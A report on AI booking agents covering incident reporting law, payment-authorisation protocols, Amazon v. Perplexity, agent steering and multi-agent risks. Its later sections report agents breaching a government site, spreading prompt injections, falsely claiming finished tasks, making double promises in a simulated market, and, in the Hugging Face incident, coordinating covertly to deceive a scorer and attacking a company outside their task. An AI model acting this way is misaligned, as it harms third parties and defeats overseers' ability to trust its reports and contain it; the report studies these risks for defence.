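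News reports differ on how far the Australian government has committed to mandatory AI incident reporting. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly.

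Companies have little reason to disclose near misses if the disclosure can be used against them, so the review also recommends that officials explore legal protection for those who report them, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. It also suggests considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

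### Responding to an incident

Suppose the booking agent emails a director's confidential itinerary to a stranger. The company could respond in this order:

1. Cancel the agent's credentials, cut its network access, and freeze the machine it runs on.
2. Copy the log, the agent's saved memory and the current settings before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
3. Search the log for the same fault in other bookings. The email that someone noticed may be the fifth of its kind.
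4. Ask the recipient to delete the message, warn the director, and finish the interrupted bookings by hand.
5. Notify those with a right to know, saying which facts are certain and which are provisional.
6. Fix the cause, repeat the failed case as a test, and restart the agent with an employee approving each payment.

The company should also tell the model's developer and the firm that supplies the harness, since other deployers may have the same problem. If a card number was stolen or a charge was wrong, the company needs to tell the card issuer at once. Insurance policies often set their own deadlines for reporting incidents.

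### Who must be told by law

Several reporting duties already exist, but they depend on the kind of harm and on who caused it:

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it; the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
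| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", mostly tied to injury, death or catastrophic risk | The state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

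An EU company would have to consider the first of these for the leaked itinerary. A ticket for the wrong Thursday would normally trigger none of them.

The Medicare breach shows the gap these laws leave. The agent broke into a government server but apparently saw no personal records and injured nobody, so even similar laws in Australia might not have required a report. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

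A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August and reported it within 72 hours, the government would have heard 57 days after the intrusion instead of 83. Shortening the 54 days before discovery requires better monitoring by the developer or the website's owner. A strict deadline could give developers a reason not to look for breaches, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents.

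First reports written to short deadlines will also contain mistakes, as OpenAI's did even after a month of checking. A rule could require a brief first notice giving the time, the system and the suspected weakness, so that the owner can fix it, with a fuller report later. The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Services Australia had an operations centre staffed around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Head Topics, Albanese said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would specify how companies must notify the government.

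## Dealing with websites, merchants and payment systems

The company's own software enforces the booking agent's mandate, but an airline runs its own systems and has to decide for itself whether to deal with the agent. It makes several such decisions during one booking:

| Stage of the Lisbon booking | What the outside party must decide | What can help it decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for flights (steps 6–11) | Does this site admit agents? | The site's terms of use |
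| | Whose agent is this? | A signed request |
| The agent enters details and pays (steps 15–17) | Did the customer authorise this purchase? | Signed proof of what the customer approved |
| The ticket turns out to be wrong | What did the customer ask for, and what did the airline sell? | The same proof, with receipts |

Merchants have reasons to hesitate about agents. In Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, Lee Campbell, who leads identity work for Android at Google, points out that a customer with an agent may never open the merchant's own site. The merchant then cannot easily ensure that the agent describes the merchant's products and conditions accurately.

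### Reaching the site

An agent can use an airline's website as a person does, by reading pages and clicking buttons, but a redesign may then stop it from booking flights. The airline can avoid this by running a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lists tools such as "search flights" with the details each one needs. When the agent calls that tool, the server returns fares as data.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for messages between agents. The booking agent could ask the airline's agent for a seat on a flight that reaches Lisbon before noon on Thursday and let it work out how to find one. This suits vague requests, but the airline's agent also runs on a model, so it may misread the request or recommend a more expensive fare. Neither MCP nor A2A by itself shows the airline that the company approved a particular purchase.

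### Showing whose agent it is

Browsers identify themselves to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. Developers can set this string to anything, so an agent can pass for an ordinary browser.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The agent's provider publishes one key and keeps a matching private key secret. The agent uses the private key to sign each request, including the site's address and the time, and the site checks the signature against the published key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature, and can't reuse an old one at another site or a day later. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies this method to shopping agents.

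A valid signature shows which provider an agent comes from, but it doesn't show that the agent will behave well. It also makes the agent easy to block, so a provider that expects to be blocked has a reason not to sign. The card industry has no common method for identifying agents yet. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, says only that it may cover the subject in future publications.

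### One payment, message by message

Google's payment protocol, AP2, is meant to prove that a customer authorised a purchase. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and therefore requires deterministic code to perform every check.

AP2 involves the agent, the merchant, a credential provider that supplies the payment details, and the merchant's payment processor. The user must give consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control.

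AP2 uses the word "mandate" for a signed digital document about a purchase. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the user agreed to buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that she agreed to pay for it. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, while a closed one covers a specific purchase. If the employee isn't present when the agent buys her ticket to Lisbon, the messages go in this order:

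1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which might allow one return ticket to Lisbon on Thursday for at most 400 euros, and adds its own public key. The employee reads and signs them on the trusted surface.
2. The agent chooses a flight. The airline sends it the final checkout, with the flight, date and price, and signs it.
3. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Each contains a hash of the airline's checkout, and the agent signs both with its private key.
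4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and limits and returns a payment credential.
5. The agent sends the airline this credential with the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The airline checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed and that the purchase is within the limits.
6. The airline's payment processor checks that the credential covers this checkout, takes the payment and signs a receipt. The airline issues a separate receipt for the order.

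If the employee is present, she sees the final checkout and signs the closed mandates herself. Whether or not she is present, a provider that the merchant and card companies trust can vouch for her consent instead, but this is weaker evidence of what she saw than her own signature.

AP2 works alongside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online checkouts. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), the Checkout Mandate must contain the merchant's signed offer, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature. The airline can't later claim that it offered a different flight, nor can the company claim that its agent accepted a different price. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, the merchant must refuse any purchase without a Checkout Mandate.

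These checks can catch a mistake that the company's own payment rules would miss. If the employee signed for this Thursday and the agent picks next Thursday, the purchase is outside her limits and the airline should refuse it. This requires the airline's software to support limits on travel dates, and AP2 lets industries define new kinds of limit. But the agent also drafts the open mandates, so if it misreads the date at that stage and the employee signs without noticing, every later check will pass.

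Another weakness is that an agent could reuse a permission. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent to obey this rule. If a hijacked agent showed the same 400-euro permission to three airlines, none of them could see the other two sales, though a credential provider that handled all three could. EMVCo's draft framework proposes a shared record of what a customer has approved and how much of it an agent has used. Card companies and merchants could consult this record, which would also help with monthly budgets and recurring purchases.

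### Rival schemes and their present state

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Both companies have contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its working group on payments. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a payment token that works only for one merchant and up to a set amount. This limits what a thief could do with the token, but a spending limit gives less information about what the customer wanted than a signed description of the purchase does.

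Merchants would rather not support every scheme separately. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make their protocols work together. EMVCo's framework was still a draft, open for comment until the end of September 2026.

American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. The customer approves the instructions, such as the merchant and maximum budget, before the agent buys anything. The agent then exchanges proof of that approval for a payment credential that replaces the card number. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the framework had no live integrations at that point. A company choosing a scheme for its booking agent should therefore ask which of its airlines already accept each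 scheme.

### Raising a dispute

If the airline sells the agent a ticket for the wrong Thursday, AP2 lets whoever decides the dispute recompute the hashes to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong to the same sale. The documents then show what the employee approved and what the airline offered.

AP2 doesn't specify who decides a dispute or how long anyone must keep the documents. Only the agent and the merchant are expected to have the Checkout Mandate, so a card issuer would have to request it from one of the parties to the dispute. The specification says automatic retrieval would be very useful but leaves it for later.

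American Express says it will start protecting eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must first try to return the purchase, and ABC Money reports that claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" item. Someone can check whether an agent followed an employee's instruction to book a Thursday flight, but not an instruction to book a convenient one. For now, customers' legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card regulations, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a conference covered by Biometric Update.

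### Amazon v. Perplexity

None of these protocols requires a website to admit an agent. The first US federal appeals court case on whether agents may use a site against its owner's wishes concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and chose not to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

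Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers without permission. It relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against a company called Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court in that case allowed a site to withdraw a third party's access even if users had willingly given that party their passwords. Amazon also complained that it has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

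Perplexity replied that its servers never contact Amazon's, because all the data passes through the user's computer. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout, and said that any intent behind the purchase is the user's. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue, since agents "don't have eyeballs" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

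In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. The appeals court soon put the ban on hold, and overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The court treated the assistant as a tool and found that, on the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon's computers with its help. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

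The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court considered this harm rather abstract, and thought it equally unclear how far customers who had chosen to use the assistant would hold it responsible. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

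The ruling is narrow. The court left open whether the answer would change if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant, and whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Site owners may therefore be unable to use hacking law against some agents, but the ruling doesn't require them to serve those agents.

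On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law.

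*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge in that case narrowed the amended lawsuit around the start of December but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says should respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. The comparison works if the agent is a business that sells access to other people's shops, but less well if it is more like an assistant a customer sends on an errand with her own account. Perplexity's Comet has features of both, because it uses the customer's account but Perplexity's servers direct the clicks.

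Amazon has a stronger case when it asks agents to identify themselves, since a shop that can't tell agents from people will struggle to investigate a faulty order. But if agents must identify themselves and shops may refuse any of them, a dominant shop can exclude every agent except its own. This is a real concern with Amazon, which launched its own agent products in 2025.

Airlines have an interest in the appeal, and their US trade association filed a brief in it. If an airline that carries a fifth of the company's travellers blocked the booking agent, staff would have to make 1,000 bookings a month themselves, and the company would lose 15,000 of the 75,000 euros the agent saves. The company should read each airline's terms before relying on the agent, and get written permission from the largest airlines.

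### Loyalty and steering

An agent can have a valid identity and mandate and still favour the wrong seller. Suppose a travel platform supplies a company's booking agent and earns commission from certain airlines. The agent might choose those airlines whenever their fares are within the company's travel policy. If this raised the average fare by 3%, or 12 euros, the company would pay an extra 60,000 euros a month. That would cancel most of the agent's savings, yet none of the tickets would count as faulty.

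Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, use the term "platform agent" for an agent that serves the platform controlling it. Shopping sites already favour their own products and those of advertisers, but a shopper can scroll past the sponsored results or look elsewhere. Someone who delegates the search to a platform agent may never see the alternatives. After years of use, an agent also has enough information about a user to influence her individually, and she loses the benefit of that information if she switches providers.

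Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm because the platforms already have the users and the data, and can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. As an alternative, they propose "agent advocates", which act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Such agents would need capable open models and affordable computing power, because a platform that supplies the model can withdraw it or forbid uses that threaten its revenue. They would also need shared protocols, credentials and clearinghouses (independent services that check transactions for fraud and collusion). Regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking agents, which Amazon wants to be free to do.

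The paper addresses several objections to agent advocates. Platform agents may be more convenient and better secured. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user, and a company that builds an agent advocate today may find it more profitable to build a platform agent later. Kapoor and colleagues answer that loyalty is a matter of degree and that even partial progress is worthwhile. Open models help with the last objection, since a user whose provider changes course could move to another that runs the same model, but they don't help if the agent misunderstands what the user wants.

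Amazon defends its own shopping pages by saying that outside agents bypass its personalisation and show people products that don't reflect their purchase history. A shop may well know things about a returning customer that a new agent doesn't, but Amazon also profits from the advertising that the agent skips.

An agent that is independent of the shop may still not act in its user's interests. Perplexity says it defends people's right to choose their own AI. But CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports a November 2026 lawsuit in which two Comet users allege that the browser recorded the websites they visited after they had switched tracking off. No court has ruled on the allegation.

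Kapoor and colleagues base their argument on commercial incentives and platforms' past conduct, and they didn't test any agents for steering. The company can test its own agent, for example with 200 made-up searches that each offer two flights with the same price, times and conditions, one from an airline that pays the platform commission and one from an airline that doesn't. It should assign the airline names at random, so that neither the order of the results nor small differences between the flights can explain a preference. An agent with no preference between the airlines would choose the commission-paying one between 86 and 114 times in 95% of such tests. If the agent chose that airline 130 times, the company could raise the airline's prices in the searches by a few euros at a time to find out how much more the agent would pay for its flights. The company should repeat the test after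 every update, because the platform can change the agent at any time.

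## What changes when very many agents act at once

Companies in most industries have begun to use AI agents, but many are still working out which tasks suit the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, reports this from conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Most of the agents it describes are internal assistants whose work staff can check or customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. Firms rarely connect their agents to each other on purpose.

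Private individuals face fewer checks. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) counts more than 2 million monthly users of OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, and 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Only about 12% of those registered agents were active during the period studied, so registrations are a poor measure of how many agents are at work. When Moltbook had 1.5 million agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or one person for every 88 agents.

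A company that tests only its own agent learns little about what happens when that agent interacts with others or when thousands of copies run at once.

### Shared failure

Suppose 1,000 firms use booking agents, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, about ten firms have a fault each month, and the number is nearly always between 4 and 17. If all the firms run the same model and the fault is in the model, the average is still ten a month, but no firm has a fault in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the other month. Testing one agent can't distinguish the two cases, because its chance of failure is 1% a month in both.

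The difference matters because firms need other people's help to recover. Suppose a faulty model update makes a tenth of the company's bookings wrong for one day. The company makes about 250 bookings per working day, so it gets 25 wrong tickets and loses 10,000 euros. Airline staff can probably rebook those travellers. If 1,000 similar companies have the same fault, 25,000 travellers need new tickets on the same day, and the airlines may not have enough staff or seats.

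Switching some firms to other models has limited benefit. Staufer and colleagues found only three families of models behind almost all the agents they studied, so firms have few alternatives. Different models also make similar mistakes. *Risks and Controls* cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

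Overlapping errors also weaken a vote among agents. If three agents check a booking and each misses a fault 10% of the time, a majority misses it in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% when all three make the same errors. Agents that see each other's answers also tend to move towards the majority, whether or not it is right. The company can reduce this second problem by having each agent answer before seeing the others' answers.

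The company can also keep a second model ready in case an update to the first is faulty, provided it has tested both.

### Errors and instructions that spread

*Risks and Controls* describes a short-term contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport and travel class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would find two empty fields and ask for the missing details.

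Such misunderstandings are common. Cemri and colleagues studied systems with several agents and found that about a third of failures came from poor coordination between them. Barrak studied a chain in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, because the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier mistakes.

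An invented fact can last even longer if agents store it somewhere they all trust. In AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Mixing models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

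Hostile instructions can spread in the same way. An agent that falls for prompt injection may pass the planted text on to the agents it works with, and each of those may do the same. Whether the attack grows depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent infects:

R = m × p

where m is the number of agents it contacts and p is the share of them that follow the instruction. If each hijacked agent contacts ten others and 20% comply, R is 2, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024 hijacked agents. If better defences cut p to 5%, R is 0.5 and the attack dies out. A defence that still fails one time in 20 can therefore stop an outbreak, provided that most agents have it. The formula assumes that every message reaches an agent that hasn't seen the text before, and that the text doesn't change. In practice, a hijacked agent can reword the instruction, which makes it harder to filter.

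Researchers counted 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicates from one account.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six OpenClaw agents as they dealt with each other and with many people at once. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to them, sometimes trying to make them fail.

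The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, used up computing resources in loops, and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent was supposed to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Other attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge an email.

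These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The agents had far more freedom than a sensible company would give its booking agent, and people started most of their actions. The study also doesn't compare the group with the same agents working alone, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from contact between them.

### Markets full of agents

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy and sell on behalf of invented people. They ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, each with a different model. They then continued copies of each market from day 30 for another week, with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. Each model ran three times in each market, for 45 runs in total: once with ordinary instructions, once with sales targets and deadlines, and once with instructions to exploit other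 traders.

| Instructions | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer; 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated |
| Targets and deadlines | Every model made more double promises; agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921 |
| Exploit other traders | 33.4% of agreed deals went through with such a fault, and 55.5% for GPT-5.4 |

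Agents evidently don't need bad instructions to make promises they can't keep. Deadlines seem to make this worse, but the agents also agreed 32% more deals under deadline pressure, so the increase in double promises doesn't show that each deal became riskier. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, so differences between models are uncertain. The market also made double promises easy because it didn't reserve an item once the seller had accepted an offer, as an airline's booking system normally does with a seat.

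Tested agents earned an average of 20 dollars a week each under ordinary instructions and 33 dollars when instructed to exploit others. The increase came mostly from sales of items the sellers never had. A deployer has little financial reason to correct an agent whose misconduct is profitable, so the market's operator has to look for such faults.

The same is true of collusion. Pricing agents can learn that rivals will match a price cut and often follow a price rise, so each keeps its prices high without communicating with the others. Assad and colleagues found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competing stations. That software did not use language models, but researchers have since produced similar behaviour in simulations with agents that do. If airlines' pricing agents raised fares by 5% in this way, the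 company would pay an extra 100,000 euros a month, more than the 75,000 euros its booking agent saves.

Agents can also exhaust a shared resource. In Piatti and colleagues' GovSim simulations, groups of language models managed fish stocks, pasture and pollution. With neutral instructions, they usually used up the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. An agent that detects overuse by others may even increase its own use, since it can gain by taking more before the resource runs out.

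Booking agents could overload a shared resource such as an airline's website. Suppose the airline cancels a flight and 1,000 agents search for a replacement. If each repeats a failed search every second, the site receives 60,000 requests a minute and may stop responding. Waiting a minute between attempts would cut the load to 1,000 requests a minute. Agents that all prefer the cheapest early flight will also compete for the same few seats and push up the fare.

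### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could use the store to leave messages for each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought only one or two agents had attacked the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

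The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to deceive the scoring program, shared what they found and divided up the work. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could spoil their own results but would inform the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, so testing the agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do.

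Much of this effort rested on the false belief that the scorer would check how the agents had obtained their answers. The agents had found a way to produce the answers, and they passed this belief on to new arrivals. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined it even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

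The investigators had to use AI agents to analyse the records, though these agents were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The 700 participants can't be used to estimate a general rate, because the agents that found the message board were often those with impossible tasks.

The incident shows that cutting agents off from the internet doesn't isolate them from each other. Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a channel between them. The company's channels include calendars, shared folders and the notes field on an expense claim, so it should list what its agents can reach in common as well as what each can reach alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents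 become more capable.

### When nobody has a reason to act

A fault can do a lot of damage in total even when each firm loses too little to justify investigating it. Suppose a fault costs 1,000 firms 2,000 euros each, or 2 million euros in total. If finding the cause costs 20,000 euros, no single firm has a financial reason to pay for it. Each firm also has only its own logs, in which the fault may look like a minor oddity.

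Better records don't always settle who should act. *Risks and Controls* distinguishes cases where part of the record is missing, where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, and where there was no decisive step. The rush for seats after a cancelled flight belongs to the last group, since every agent did what its principal wanted. In such a case, someone must already have the authority to slow all the agents down before the rush begins. On a single platform, the operator can have this authority. If a failure spreads through several platforms, no operator can stop it alone, and it is unclear whether the law would protect one that tried.

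### What each boundary adds

*Risks and Controls* sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents are certain to share. In the first of its three tiers, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, which they either negotiate or take from a platform. Teams within one company can also belong here if each governs its own agents. In the third, the open internet, agents may share no rules at all. The duties accumulate from one tier to the next. For the booking agent, they might look like this:

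| Boundary crossed | Example | New difficulty | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The booking agent sends receipts to the company's expenses agent | Agents misread each other | Fixed forms for messages, tests of both agents together, a stop command that reaches every agent |
| Team | The sales team's assistant requests trips | Teams use the same words differently | Shared definitions, such as whether "deadline" means departure or arrival |
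| Organisation | Another firm's agent searches for flights | The company can't inspect that agent or reverse what it does | A contract covering joint tests, signed logs, incident reports and disputes |
| Shared platform | The agent buys through a travel marketplace | Sellers' agents have opposing interests, and only the platform can detect some patterns | A check of the platform's monitoring and cancellation periods before joining |
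| Open internet | The agent negotiates with an unknown hotel's agent | Nobody vouches for the other side | Distrust of every message, caps on spending and requests, and the option of not dealing at all |

A company can cross one of these boundaries without deciding to. If an employee uses her own OpenClaw agent to write her travel requests, the booking agent is dealing with an agent the company doesn't govern, even though the messages come from her address.

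Rules that work inside the company can also fail at the boundary. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then lowers the limit to 10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer then has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The booking agent's authorisation server avoids this by checking the mandate before every payment.

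A company that uses a booking agent on the open internet can either restrict it to a narrow task or let it deal more freely with agents that follow voluntary standards. The second option depends on institutions that barely exist. Ruan listed 64 functions that he thinks a society of agents needs, such as settling disputes and enforcing rules, and found public evidence of at most 19% of them around OpenClaw. Other researchers might not choose the sociological theory behind his list, but *Risks and Controls* also finds that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. The company should therefore keep its agent to approved sellers.

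### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Most of the evidence concerns small groups of agents. The measures meant for whole markets or the open internet are mostly proposals:

| Countermeasure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed forms for messages between agents | Studies of failed systems support them, though agents can still interpret a field differently |
| Rewording messages in transit to destroy hidden codes | Blocks many hidden signals but not all |
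| Mixing models | Models' errors overlap, and the mixed group in AI Village still accepted an invented list |
| Automatic pauses when activity surges | Stock exchanges use them; no equivalent covers several agent platforms |
| Reputation scores for agents | Proposed; no deployed system both resists fake accounts and encourages honest criticism |
| Monitoring a whole population of agents | Proposed; on the open internet nobody is in a position to do it |
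| Joint tests by several firms | Early development |

Reputation scores are easy to manipulate when one person can register many agents and have them give each other high ratings. Tying each agent to a verified owner would expose the manipulation, but it requires an identity system that doesn't exist yet.

Simulated markets are the most practical way to test these measures before real money is involved. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides one in which agents for diners deal with agents for restaurants. Researchers can use it to study how well agents resist persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection, and whether the order of offers affects their choices. A travel company could similarly run 100 copies of its booking agent on a replica of an airline's site with 40 seats left, and count repeated searches, duplicate purchases and any messages the copies leave for each other. This would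 show how the company's own agents interfere with one another, but the company would have to guess how other firms' agents behave.

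## Who answers for the agent's mistakes

The law treats an AI agent as a tool, so an agent can't owe anyone money. Suppose the booking agent misreads the client's invitation and buys a non-refundable 400-euro ticket for the wrong Thursday. The company bought the agent from a supplier, which built it on another firm's model. The loss could fall on the employee, the company, the supplier, the model's developer or the airline, depending partly on the country.

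### Whether the ticket is binding

In the United States, the purchase would almost certainly bind the company. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under Ohio's version, reproduced by Trellis, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, so the airline can normally enforce its no-refund condition.

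UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, published the Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. The law has no force until a country enacts it. Its central rule determines which person an automated system's act is attributed to. The parties can agree on a method of attribution. If they haven't, the act is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

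The guide's factors for identifying the user include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the act. All three point to the company. If a court instead treated the employee as the user because she started the task, ordinary agency law could still attribute the purchase to her employer.

An optional article could protect the company by preventing the airline from relying on the purchase if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. A ticket for the wrong Thursday looks like any other ticket, so the company probably couldn't meet the second condition. It might succeed if the agent had bought 40 seats on one flight for the same passenger. It would also have a better case if the airline had received the employee's signed purchase limits, which included the right date, and sold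 the ticket anyway.

The first test is hard for a careful company to meet. If its own trials showed that 2% of bookings were faulty, it can hardly claim that a faulty booking could not reasonably have been expected.

Businesses don't have to wait for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, drafted terms that companies can put into their own contracts. The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and they would treat the same ticket differently:

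| An outcome is unexpected if it | Does the wrong Thursday qualify? |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No, if the contract allows tickets for any date |
| Was not reasonable to expect from this kind of system | Doubtful, since agents sometimes misread dates |
| Departs from the parameters or objectives the user set | Yes, because the employee asked for this Thursday |

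The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft. An airline won't negotiate such terms over one ticket, but it might for a customer that buys 60,000 a year. A travel platform could also include them in the rules all its users accept.

### When the airline has to pay

An airline may have to pay if its own system misled the buyer. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page explaining Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow requests after travel.

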